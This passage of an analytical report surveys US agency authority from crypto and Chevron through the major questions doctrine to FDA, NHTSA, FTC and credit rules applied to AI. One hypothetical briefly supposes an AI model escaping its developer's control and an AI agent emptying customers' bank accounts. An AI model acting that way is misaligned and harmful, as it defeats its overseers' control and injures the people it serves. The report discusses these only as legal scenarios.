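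Companies now have a much clearer idea of where they stand legally, but the new interpretation did not give spot exchanges a supervisor. The two agencies wrote that it did not change either agency's statutory authority. When the SEC decided that XRP was not a security, it gave up its claim to oversee ordinary trading in XRP, and the CFTC gained no new power to oversee that trading.

| Transaction in late 2026 | Federal oversight |
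|---|---|
| An issuer sells tokens with promises to build up their value | SEC: registration or an exemption, and fraud cases |
| Traders buy and sell futures on a token such as XRP | CFTC: full supervision of the exchange |
| An investor buys a non-security token on a spot exchange, with no issuer's promise still attached | CFTC: fraud and manipulation cases only |
| A company issues a dollar stablecoin | Bank regulators, or approved state regulators for smaller issuers, under the 2025 law |

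### One statute passed, another stalled

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep its value steady, usually at one dollar. Holders can panic, as bank depositors do, if they doubt that the issuer has the money. TerraUSD, which relied on trading incentives instead of cash reserves, collapsed in May 2022. It and a companion token lost about $40 billion in value. In March 2023 the price of USDC, a stablecoin backed by reserves, briefly fell below 90 cents because some of those reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed.

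Congress responded with the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. Only approved issuers may offer payment stablecoins in the United States. They must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and publish their reserves each month. The Act also excludes approved payment stablecoins from the legal definitions of "security" and "commodity", so the distinction between the two no longer applies to them. It takes effect no later than January 2027.

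The companion bill on trading, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would give the CFTC authority over spot exchanges for digital commodities. The House passed it in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Democrats argued that companies could use the bill to escape securities law by presenting stock-like interests as tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, its leading supporter, replied that the bill already covered anything equivalent to a security. She also described the vote as a rejection of safeguards for customers' funds, but EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that senators never voted on those provisions separately.

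The CLARITY Act will expire if it does not pass by 3 January 2027. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought it unlikely to pass because Democrats had just won control of both chambers and were discussing a broader bill of their own. The European Union has had a single law for crypto exchanges, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, since 2023. It covers tokens that fall outside existing financial law, so an exchange cannot escape supervision just because the tokens it trades aren't securities.

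### Why Congress left gaps, and when it closed them

The gaps in biotechnology and broadband opened mainly because legislators had not foreseen a new technique or business. With swaps, Congress knew about the market, had heard the CFTC's chair warn about it and had watched a hedge fund nearly bring down its trading partners, yet it passed a law that kept regulators out. An agency cannot close this kind of gap by reinterpreting the statute, because the text forbids it. Congress had some reason for its choice, since most interest-rate swaps did what their users wanted. Its mistake was to exclude products largely according to who traded them, without requiring a review if the market changed. The exclusion therefore covered credit default swaps on subprime mortgages, which hardly existed when Congress voted.

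The laws Congress passed in 1934 and 2010, and its later stablecoin law, all followed financial losses. But crises do not always lead to legislation. Four years after FTX failed, spot crypto exchanges still have no full federal supervisor. FTX's losses fell on its customers and investors and did not require the government to rescue a bank, and prosecutors could present the collapse as one man's crime. AIG's failure, by contrast, put public money at risk and angered voters.

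A law written after a crisis also tends to fit that crisis closely. Bitcoin had existed for eighteen months when President Obama signed Dodd-Frank, but the Act does not mention it.

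## How far courts let agencies stretch old statutes, 2000 to 2026

Congress wrote the 2000 exclusion for swaps into the statute, which left the CFTC nothing to reinterpret. Most old laws are vaguer. An agency can usually find words that might cover a new problem, and if someone sues, a court decides whether those words authorize it to act. Since 2000 the Supreme Court has made that test much stricter.

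### *Chevron*'s two steps

Deference took its modern form in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Under the Clean Air Act, companies in areas with dirty air needed a special permit to build or modify a major "stationary source" of pollution. The Reagan administration's EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a dirtier boiler without the permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each boiler was a source. The Supreme Court concluded that Congress had not settled the matter and accepted the EPA's reading. It told judges to proceed in two steps:

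1. Has Congress directly addressed the question? If so, its answer binds both the agency and the court.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, is the agency's reading reasonable? If so, the court must accept it.

Federal judges later cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. In 2013 the Court held that deference applied even when an agency interpreted the limits of its own jurisdiction. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, and in 2024 he wrote the opinion that overruled *Chevron*.

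### Tobacco as a drug

To regulate tobacco, the FDA relied on the phrase "the structure or any function of the body" in its 1938 Act, the same phrase it later applied to the engineered salmon. Courts had let the agency read it broadly. Wallach cites a 1951 case in which a federal appeals court let the FDA regulate phonograph records of a soothing voice "guaranteed" to put listeners to sleep.

For decades the FDA maintained that cigarettes fell outside the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act unless the seller made health claims for them. In 1972 its commissioner told Congress that applying the Act would force cigarettes off the market, because nobody could prove them safe. David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, changed the agency's position after a whistleblower code-named "Deep Cough" revealed how closely tobacco companies controlled nicotine levels. Until then the FDA had judged a maker's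 intent by its advertising. Kessler's staff argued that a company also intends the effects it knows its product will have. In 1996 the FDA issued a rule that treated cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine and restricted their sale and advertising to young people. It did not ban cigarettes, partly because some 40 million Americans were addicted.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The statutory definition alone was broad enough to include nicotine, but the majority reasoned that the Act would then require a ban on cigarettes, because it does not allow unsafe devices on the market and the FDA had found cigarettes deadly. Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, each on the assumption that adults could go on buying cigarettes. It had also not overridden the FDA's position. Wallach lists eleven bills between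 1929 and 1993 that would have put tobacco under food and drug law, none of which reached the floor. The FDA therefore lost at *Chevron*'s first step. Justice O'Connor added that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion".

Nine years later, Congress gave the FDA the authority it had claimed. The 2009 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act created a separate legal category, "tobacco product", and a test based on protecting public health. The FDA can restrict cigarettes but may not ban them outright, which removes the problem that defeated its 1996 rule. Even this law, written specifically for tobacco, left a gap because it covered only products made or derived from tobacco. Some e-cigarette makers switched to nicotine synthesized in laboratories, and Congress extended the definition to cover it in 2022.

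### Greenhouse gases as an air pollutant

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states wanted to make the EPA use a power it was trying to avoid. The Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that in its judgment contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Act defines "air pollutant" to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate carbon dioxide from cars, citing the tobacco case to argue that Congress had never meant the Act to address climate change.

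The Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority found the definition unambiguous. It distinguished the tobacco case because limits on emissions would not lead to a ban on cars, and because Congress had passed no climate laws that conflicted with EPA regulation. The EPA could still decline to act, but only for reasons related to the statute's test of whether emissions endanger health or welfare. In December 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger both, and this *endangerment finding* became the legal basis for emission limits on new vehicles.

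Both statutes had broad definitions, so their text alone does not explain why the FDA lost and the states won. Wallach developed his theory about judges and the state of Congress partly to explain the difference. Congress had legislated repeatedly on tobacco but seemed unable to act on climate.

The words "any air pollutant" caused more difficulty when the EPA applied them to factories. A large plant needs a construction permit if it can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in some industries. That is a lot of soot, but many schools and apartment buildings emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that permit applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, so it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to at least 75,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change thresholds that Congress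 had set. If the literal reading produced absurd results, the EPA had to read "air pollutant" more narrowly in this part of the Act. It could still require plants to limit greenhouse gases if they needed a permit for other pollutants. This gave the EPA authority over the sources of 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, rather than the 86 percent it had sought.

The EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan fared much worse. For existing power plants, the Act lets the agency base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had mostly taken this to mean cleaner equipment or operation at each plant. Under the plan, the "system" also included replacing coal-fired electricity with gas, wind and solar power. The agency projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. When the rule was still a proposal, Freeman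 and Spence called it the EPA's "boldest move yet" and thought the agency was taking a risk. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and ruled against it 6–3 in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

### What makes a question major

*West Virginia* turned O'Connor's remark about tobacco into a general rule. A court first asks whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power. Roberts gave no formula, but he relied on several signs:

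- The economic and political stakes are very large.
- The agency has discovered a new power in an old statute, particularly in a little-used provision.
- Congress has considered similar measures and declined to pass them.
- The decision calls for expertise the agency doesn't have.

He found all of them in the Clean Power Plan. The EPA had rarely used the provision, and never to move electricity generation from one kind of plant to another. Congress had rejected comparable climate bills, and the EPA does not run the electricity grid. In such a case, the agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute.

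In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan replied that "system" is a broad term and that Congress chose it on purpose. She also pointed out that the power industry had already met the plan's target without the plan, which makes it harder to see why the question was so important.

The Court applied similar reasoning to three measures the government took during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government lost every case.

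| Case | Statutory words | Power the government claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases | A national halt to many evictions |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Authority to "waive or modify" student-loan provisions | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt |

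### *Loper Bright* and the best reading

The major questions doctrine removed only the largest disputes from *Chevron* deference, and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that deference in ordinary disputes too. A federal fisheries agency that may require boats to carry observers decided that the owners of herring boats would have to pay them, which it estimated could cost $710 a day. The statute provided for such payments in certain other fisheries but did not mention herring. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held in June 2024 that courts must exercise independent judgment about an agency's authority and may not defer just because a statute is ambiguous.

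Agencies still have some say in how statutes are applied. Judges may give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it since Congress passed the law. When Congress uses a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to leave a choice to the agency, the court must make sure the agency stays within the limits Congress set. Older decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain binding unless the Supreme Court overrules them individually.

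In its account of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, blames anti-regulatory interests for the fall of *Chevron*. A more practical objection is about who knows enough to fill the gaps in a technical statute. At the oral argument, Justice Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed a law on artificial intelligence, and doubted that Congress would want judges to settle the questions the law left open.

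The Sixth Circuit applied the *Loper Bright* standard when it struck down the FCC's broadband rules in 2025. An agency that claims an extraordinary power also has to show clear authorization.

### The EPA gives up its power

The EPA has since used these decisions to argue that it has less authority than it thought. On 12 February 2026 it released a rule repealing its 2009 endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. The EPA (2026) put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion and described the repeal as following the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) explains that the agency now reads the vehicle provision as covering only pollution with local or regional effects. The agency also invokes the major questions doctrine and argues that limits on American vehicles would be futile.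 According to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, the EPA attributes the 2009 finding in the final rule to "a profound misreading" of *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

The 2007 decision is a serious obstacle to this argument. The majority found the statute's definition clear without deferring to anyone's interpretation, so the end of *Chevron* does not undermine the decision. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* notes that the EPA also relies on *West Virginia*. That case, however, concerned restructuring electricity generation, not limiting vehicle emissions. The EPA's better hope is that the Supreme Court will change its mind. By the time the EPA issued the repeal, all five justices in the 2007 majority had left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remained.

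Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February over the EPA's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). In a separate petition, 24 states and 10 cities also challenged the repeal (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In May a group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal, estimating that leaving it in force during the case would add 942 million metric tons of carbon dioxide (Guillén, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*, 2026). Carmakers opposed reinstating the Biden administration's climate standards, warning that they might have to restrict sales of combustion-engine vehicles to comply (Guillén, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, 2026).

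The states and environmental groups then asked for a pause themselves. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their complaint that the final rule's futility analysis used methods and data the EPA had never shown the public. A mid-August post with the same title on Watts Up With That? (2026), a blog hostile to climate regulation, reported that the court had still not scheduled the main arguments. The repeal had been in effect since April.

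### Tariffs as a way to "regulate" imports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. It lets the President block, prohibit or "regulate" various dealings in foreign property, including "importation". In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, including a rate that was at one point 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

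On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or duration, but IEEPA does neither. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. No earlier president had claimed this power in the Act's almost fifty years.

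The justices split into three groups of three over the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it and refused to make an exception for emergencies. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough without it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers.

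The dissenters asked why a president who may ban an import may not take the milder step of taxing it. The majority answered that taxing is a different kind of power, however mild the tax. This reasoning is persuasive for tariffs, but it would do little to help a company that the President had forbidden to trade.

### Who should decide when Congress has not

Defenders of these limits argue that large changes should come from a vote in Congress, because voters can remove members of Congress but not agency officials. Their best example is the tobacco case, in which a court refused to stretch an old law and Congress eventually wrote one that suited the product better. They also argue for stability, and can point to the FCC's reversals on broadband. In their view, a company that has to build factories or networks years in advance deserves fair notice of what the law requires, and should be able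 to find it in the statute.

Their case is strongest for emergency powers. Roberts observed that if the courts had accepted the tariffs, Congress could have ended them only by passing a law, which the President could veto. A Congress too divided to grant a new power will also struggle to pass a law withdrawing one.

Critics reply that a court's refusal sets policy too, because it lets policy drift continue without a vote in Congress. Freeman and Spence argue that the Congress that passed a broad statute chose to leave later decisions to an agency, and that until today's Congress legislates, it has no better claim to say what the old words mean. They also quote Judge David Sentelle, a conservative, who told a lawyer in a greenhouse gas case that any sentence beginning "Congress will surely" is "not a very convincing sentence".

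The record since 2000 favours the critics on that point. Congress took nine years to pass the tobacco law, and it has not passed a replacement for the Clean Power Plan or a general programme of student-debt cancellation. As the defenders argue, legislators may not have wanted the policy in some cases. But a court can't tell from the absence of a statute whether Congress chose not to act or was deadlocked.

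Critics also doubt that judges apply the major questions doctrine evenly. In the tariff case, Gorsuch made a similar complaint about his liberal colleagues, noting that they had read equally broad words generously when the Biden administration relied on them. The conservative dissenters had joined earlier major questions rulings but wanted an exception in this case. Such inconsistency makes it hard for companies and agencies to predict the next ruling, which weakens the fair-notice argument for the doctrine.

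### Testing a licence for AI models

Suppose the FTC uses its power over unfair practices to issue a rule that no company may release a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, without a safety licence.

The FTC would have some real arguments. Its statute lets it define unfair practices by rule and add requirements "for the purpose of preventing" them. The unfairness test covers likely injury as well as injury that has happened, and consumers can't easily protect themselves from a system they can't inspect. The FTC could also argue that Congress chose the word "unfair" to give the agency discretion, which courts must respect under *Loper Bright*.

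A court looking for the best reading would probably still rule against the licensing rule. The same provision requires the FTC to define unfair practices "with specificity" and to have reason to believe that they are "prevalent". The FTC might be able to define careless release as a practice, but the licensing rule would also forbid a careful release until an official approved it, and so would reach conduct that causes no unfair injury. A catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to describe as prevalent. When Congress wants licensing, as it does for nuclear reactors and radio stations, it normally says so and gives the agency a standard for granting the licence. Roberts drew the same kind of inference from the tariff statutes.

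The major questions doctrine would further weaken the FTC's position because the licensing rule would give the agency control over which products a large industry could sell. The FTC has never required such a licence in more than a century, and its expertise is in consumer protection and competition. Senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, but Congress did not adopt it. In the tariff case, the Court cited *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), which arose when the FTC tried to stop an Illinois candy maker from selling lottery-style packages within the state. In that case, the Court treated the agency's long failure to claim that power as evidence that it had none.

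In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FTC rule banning most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, and the agency abandoned its appeal the next year. This defeat also suggests that courts might reject an FTC licence for AI. The rule relied on a different provision, with a weaker textual basis for rulemaking, but it was a much more familiar kind of regulation than an AI licence.

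Suppose the FTC instead waits until a company releases an AI agent that empties some customers' bank accounts, then sues, alleging that the company skipped basic tests and ignored warnings. Waiting makes the FTC's action much easier to defend. The customers have lost money they could not have protected, and the FTC can compare the harm with the cost of testing. *Wyndham* supports treating careless security as unfair, and an order against one company would not reorganize an industry. The company could still dispute causation or what tests the law required, and under *LabMD* any order would have to be specific. The order would also come after the loss and bind only that company.

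A national-security order could take effect sooner. The President could declare an emergency under IEEPA and forbid a developer to give companies in a hostile country access to a model. The statute expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and presidents have used it that way for decades. The tariff ruling helps the government here because the Court contrasted taxes with these powers. The developer's best defense might be the statute's exemption for "informational materials", which judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's models in 2026, rest on a separate statute.

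The emergency order is legally much weaker if its real purpose is to prevent accidents at home. An American company that loses control of its own model in California is not obviously a threat from abroad, and a release to American users may involve no foreign property. The President would then be using a sanctions law as a domestic safety law, and courts would demand clear authorization for that, as they would from the FTC.

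The licensing rule would be the hardest of the three to defend, because the FTC would need a broad new power over a whole industry and would have neither explicit statutory words nor past practice to support it. It would also be the only one to require a safety check from every developer before release. The FTC would have a better chance with a narrow rule against a documented practice, such as selling consumers an agent that can spend their money and that they can't switch off. Such a rule would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control before anyone had bought it.

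## Sector regulators apply existing law to AI, 2016 to 2026

Many AI products do jobs that old statutes already cover, and since about 2016 American agencies have applied those statutes to AI with fairly little legal trouble. Software that reads medical scans is a medical device, a robotaxi is a motor vehicle, and a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. However, no agency clearly has the power to license AI models themselves.

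### Medical devices and intended use

The FDA's power over medical software depends on the statutory definition of a device, an article "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition to exclude software for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, along with some "clinical decision support" software that gives clinicians a recommendation and lets them check the basis for it. Whether other software counts as a device depends on its intended use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes this as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

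The FDA's requirements for a medical device depend on its risk. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally sell them without review. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually shows that the device is equivalent to one already on the market or, if there is none, asks the FDA to create a new category. High-risk devices need full approval.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In the maker's test of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without. The FDA could judge those figures because the device answered one question about one disease. By September 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component,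 according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

The health department told MedTech Dive that none of them was a generative AI device. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a large language model to talk to patients. A fixed protocol determines the clinical decisions, which may be why the department doesn't count it.

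Generative AI software can accidentally cross the legal boundary that separates medical devices from other software. Software that summarizes a consultation may not be a device, but the FDA observes that if it invents a diagnosis nobody mentioned, it has done something quite different from summarizing. The agency's whole regulatory scheme is based on the assumption that a product has a stable purpose.

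### One model, two products

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A small company uses it to build an app for clinics that identifies the likely disease from a photograph of a patient's rash. The developer also offers the model to the public as a chatbot. A user uploads the same photograph, asks what the rash is and gets the same answer.

| | Clinic app | General chatbot |
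|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Diagnosing skin disease | Answering questions on any subject |
| Treatment by the FDA | Medical device | Outside device regulation |
| Who must produce evidence | The app company | Nobody |
| If the underlying model changes | The app company must assess the effect and may need a new review | The developer can release the new version |

The clinic app is a device because it analyses a patient's image and returns a diagnosis. The small company must prove that the finished app is safe and effective, and it remains responsible for the app even though another company controls the model. The FDA holds that foundation models, its term for models that developers can adapt to many tasks, are generally not intended as medical devices. A company that builds a device on a foundation model may find it hard to learn how the model's developer trained it.

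The chatbot gets no review, even though it reaches more people and has no clinician to catch its mistakes. This is hard to justify based on risk, but it follows from a statute that covers products according to their purpose.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results, but OpenAI said in its announcement that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, argue that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA may also consider a product's design and what its maker knows about actual use. Martin and Peile argue that a company has designed a diagnostic product if it expects people to ask for diagnoses and doesn't build in a barrier.

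Their reading of "intended use" is sound and resembles the argument that David Kessler's FDA made about nicotine, but its limits are unclear. It could also cover search engines, whose owners know that people type symptoms into them. The case is stronger for ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to a patient's own records, but the FDA hasn't tested the argument against any general chatbot. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) opposed FDA regulation even of chatbots built for mental health, predicting that costly regulation would deprive people of simple help. That is a reason not to use the authority, but it doesn't settle whether the FDA has it.

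### The FDA's position in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA slightly loosened its policy by revising its guidance on clinical decision support and wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the agency had not asked for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size, and that neither document mentioned AI. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA would ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), did not consider this a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA opened a much larger discussion in August.

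Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, went further in a television interview, saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Taken literally, his statement would exempt a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home.

The August discussion paper would score a generative function both on how far it directs or performs an action and on how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. According to Innolitics, the paper's examples include suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which carries little risk, and telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care, which carries a lot, though both only provide information. An instruction still counts as an instruction when it comes with advice to consult a doctor.

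Because nobody can test every conversation, the FDA is considering a method borrowed from medical training. A device would first undergo standardized tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, including whether it stays within its role when a user tries to push it beyond that role. The maker would then check it in realistic conditions, such as by running it silently alongside ordinary care. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which sells services to companies that would benefit, favours that trade, arguing that a study done before launch captures only one version of a model. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) reports that the FDA has been reluctant in practice to make such trades. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority.

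FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not commit the agency to anything. On its page about the paper, the agency says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether existing law would support its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also leaves open which functions count as devices, which determines the chatbot's status. Another doubt concerns the division of power between the states and the federal government. States license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, says the paper received more than 500 comments.

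Meanwhile, companies design their products to avoid triggering regulation, as the developer of the bluegrass did. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to paperwork and similar tasks.

### Recalls and crash reports for automated driving

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, American carmakers can sell a new model without prior approval once they certify that it meets federal standards. If a defect later creates an unreasonable safety risk, they must tell owners and repair it free of charge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a company refuses. In 2016 the agency announced that the defect provisions covered automated-driving software. It also told Google that it would treat the computer system in the company's planned self-driving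 car as the "driver" mentioned in some federal standards.

A recall system depends on reports of failures. In June 2021, NHTSA used its power to demand information from manufacturers and ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes, with serious ones due within a day. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, became the main test of that order. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 cars that November. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete reports, then admitted in a criminal case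 that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

NHTSA had advantages that the FTC often lacks: it was entitled to prompt reports, it could require a repair, and nobody could dispute whose product had failed. But California's motor vehicle department, not NHTSA, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road three weeks after the crash. It could do so because California requires a permit to operate them and can suspend it.

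The defect power is also weaker when the fault lies in how a person and a machine interact. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and added more warnings through a software update. Within months NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. NHTSA had no federal standard for how attentive a driver must be, so it had to argue about each remedy after the fact.

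### Deception, and the limits of blaming a tool

When a company exaggerates what its AI product can do, the FTC can apply the same law it applies to exaggerated claims about any other product. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In January 2025, the agency finalized an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

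The Rytr case was harder because the alleged deception was by the company's customers. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for producing reviews and testimonials. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's only likely use was to deceive. The FTC claimed both that Rytr gave others the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and that offering the feature was itself unfair. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order banning it from selling any such service. Two Republican commissioners dissented.

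A year later one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman, and the FTC cancelled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* dates the decision to 22 December 2025 and describes it as the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review old orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which a supplier can be liable for customers' deception:

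1. It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
2. Its product is inherently deceptive.
3. It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fit none of them. Rytr had written no false advertisement, and a tool that drafts reviews has honest uses. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. The unfairness theory also failed because the complaint showed no likely injury to consumers and dismissed the feature's benefits without evidence.

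Ferguson had compared the original theory to blaming the makers of pencils and typewriters. The comparison is too generous to Rytr, because the FTC had said that Rytr's feature, unlike a pencil, added details of a purchase that the user never mentioned. But the complaint contained little about what happened to the reviews. Ferguson had also set out his legal objections ten months before the AI Action Plan existed, so the reversal was more than obedience to the White House. The reversal matters most for general-purpose models, which have many honest uses and whose developers seldom know what a particular customer will do.

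Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, raise a different problem because the possible harm comes from the product's ordinary use. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested these products for harm, limited children's use and informed parents. The statute lets the agency demand such reports without suspecting anyone of an offence. The agency can learn a great deal that way but cannot set a safety standard. To act against a company that has made no misleading claim about its companion's safety, it would have to prove unfairness.

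### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that this duty applies when they use complex algorithms, even if they don't understand their own models. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the standard form if it isn't the real one.

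With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the main reason for a refusal by simple arithmetic. Suppose applicants who just pass average 150 points for payment history, 120 for income and 90 for the age of their accounts, while a refused applicant scores 140, 60 and 85. She falls short by 10, 60 and 5, so income is the main reason. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. Lenders therefore estimate each factor's contribution, often with Shapley values, which average the change in the score when that factor is added to each possible combination of the others. The estimates depend on the baseline and on how the method treats correlated factors, so two defensible calculations can rank the reasons differently.

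In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included inadequate refusal notices and a failure to test its AI model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Requiring lenders to explain refusals gives regulators something specific to check and lets applicants challenge mistakes, though only after they have been refused. A notice can also give the accurate reason for a refusal even when the model behind it is badly built.

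### A list of powers that few agencies made

In November 2020 the White House tried to find out how many existing laws gave agencies authority over AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, issued memorandum M-21-06 under an AI order that President Trump had signed the year before. The office directed agencies with regulatory powers to identify those laws, describe the information they collected from companies and publish their plans by May 2021.

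A new president had taken office by the deadline, and few agencies published plans. In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found plans from only five of the 41 agencies they examined. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the health department's the only detailed response. The memorandum set no penalty for not responding. Agencies also had good reason to understate their powers, since listing one would have invited the question of why they weren't using it.

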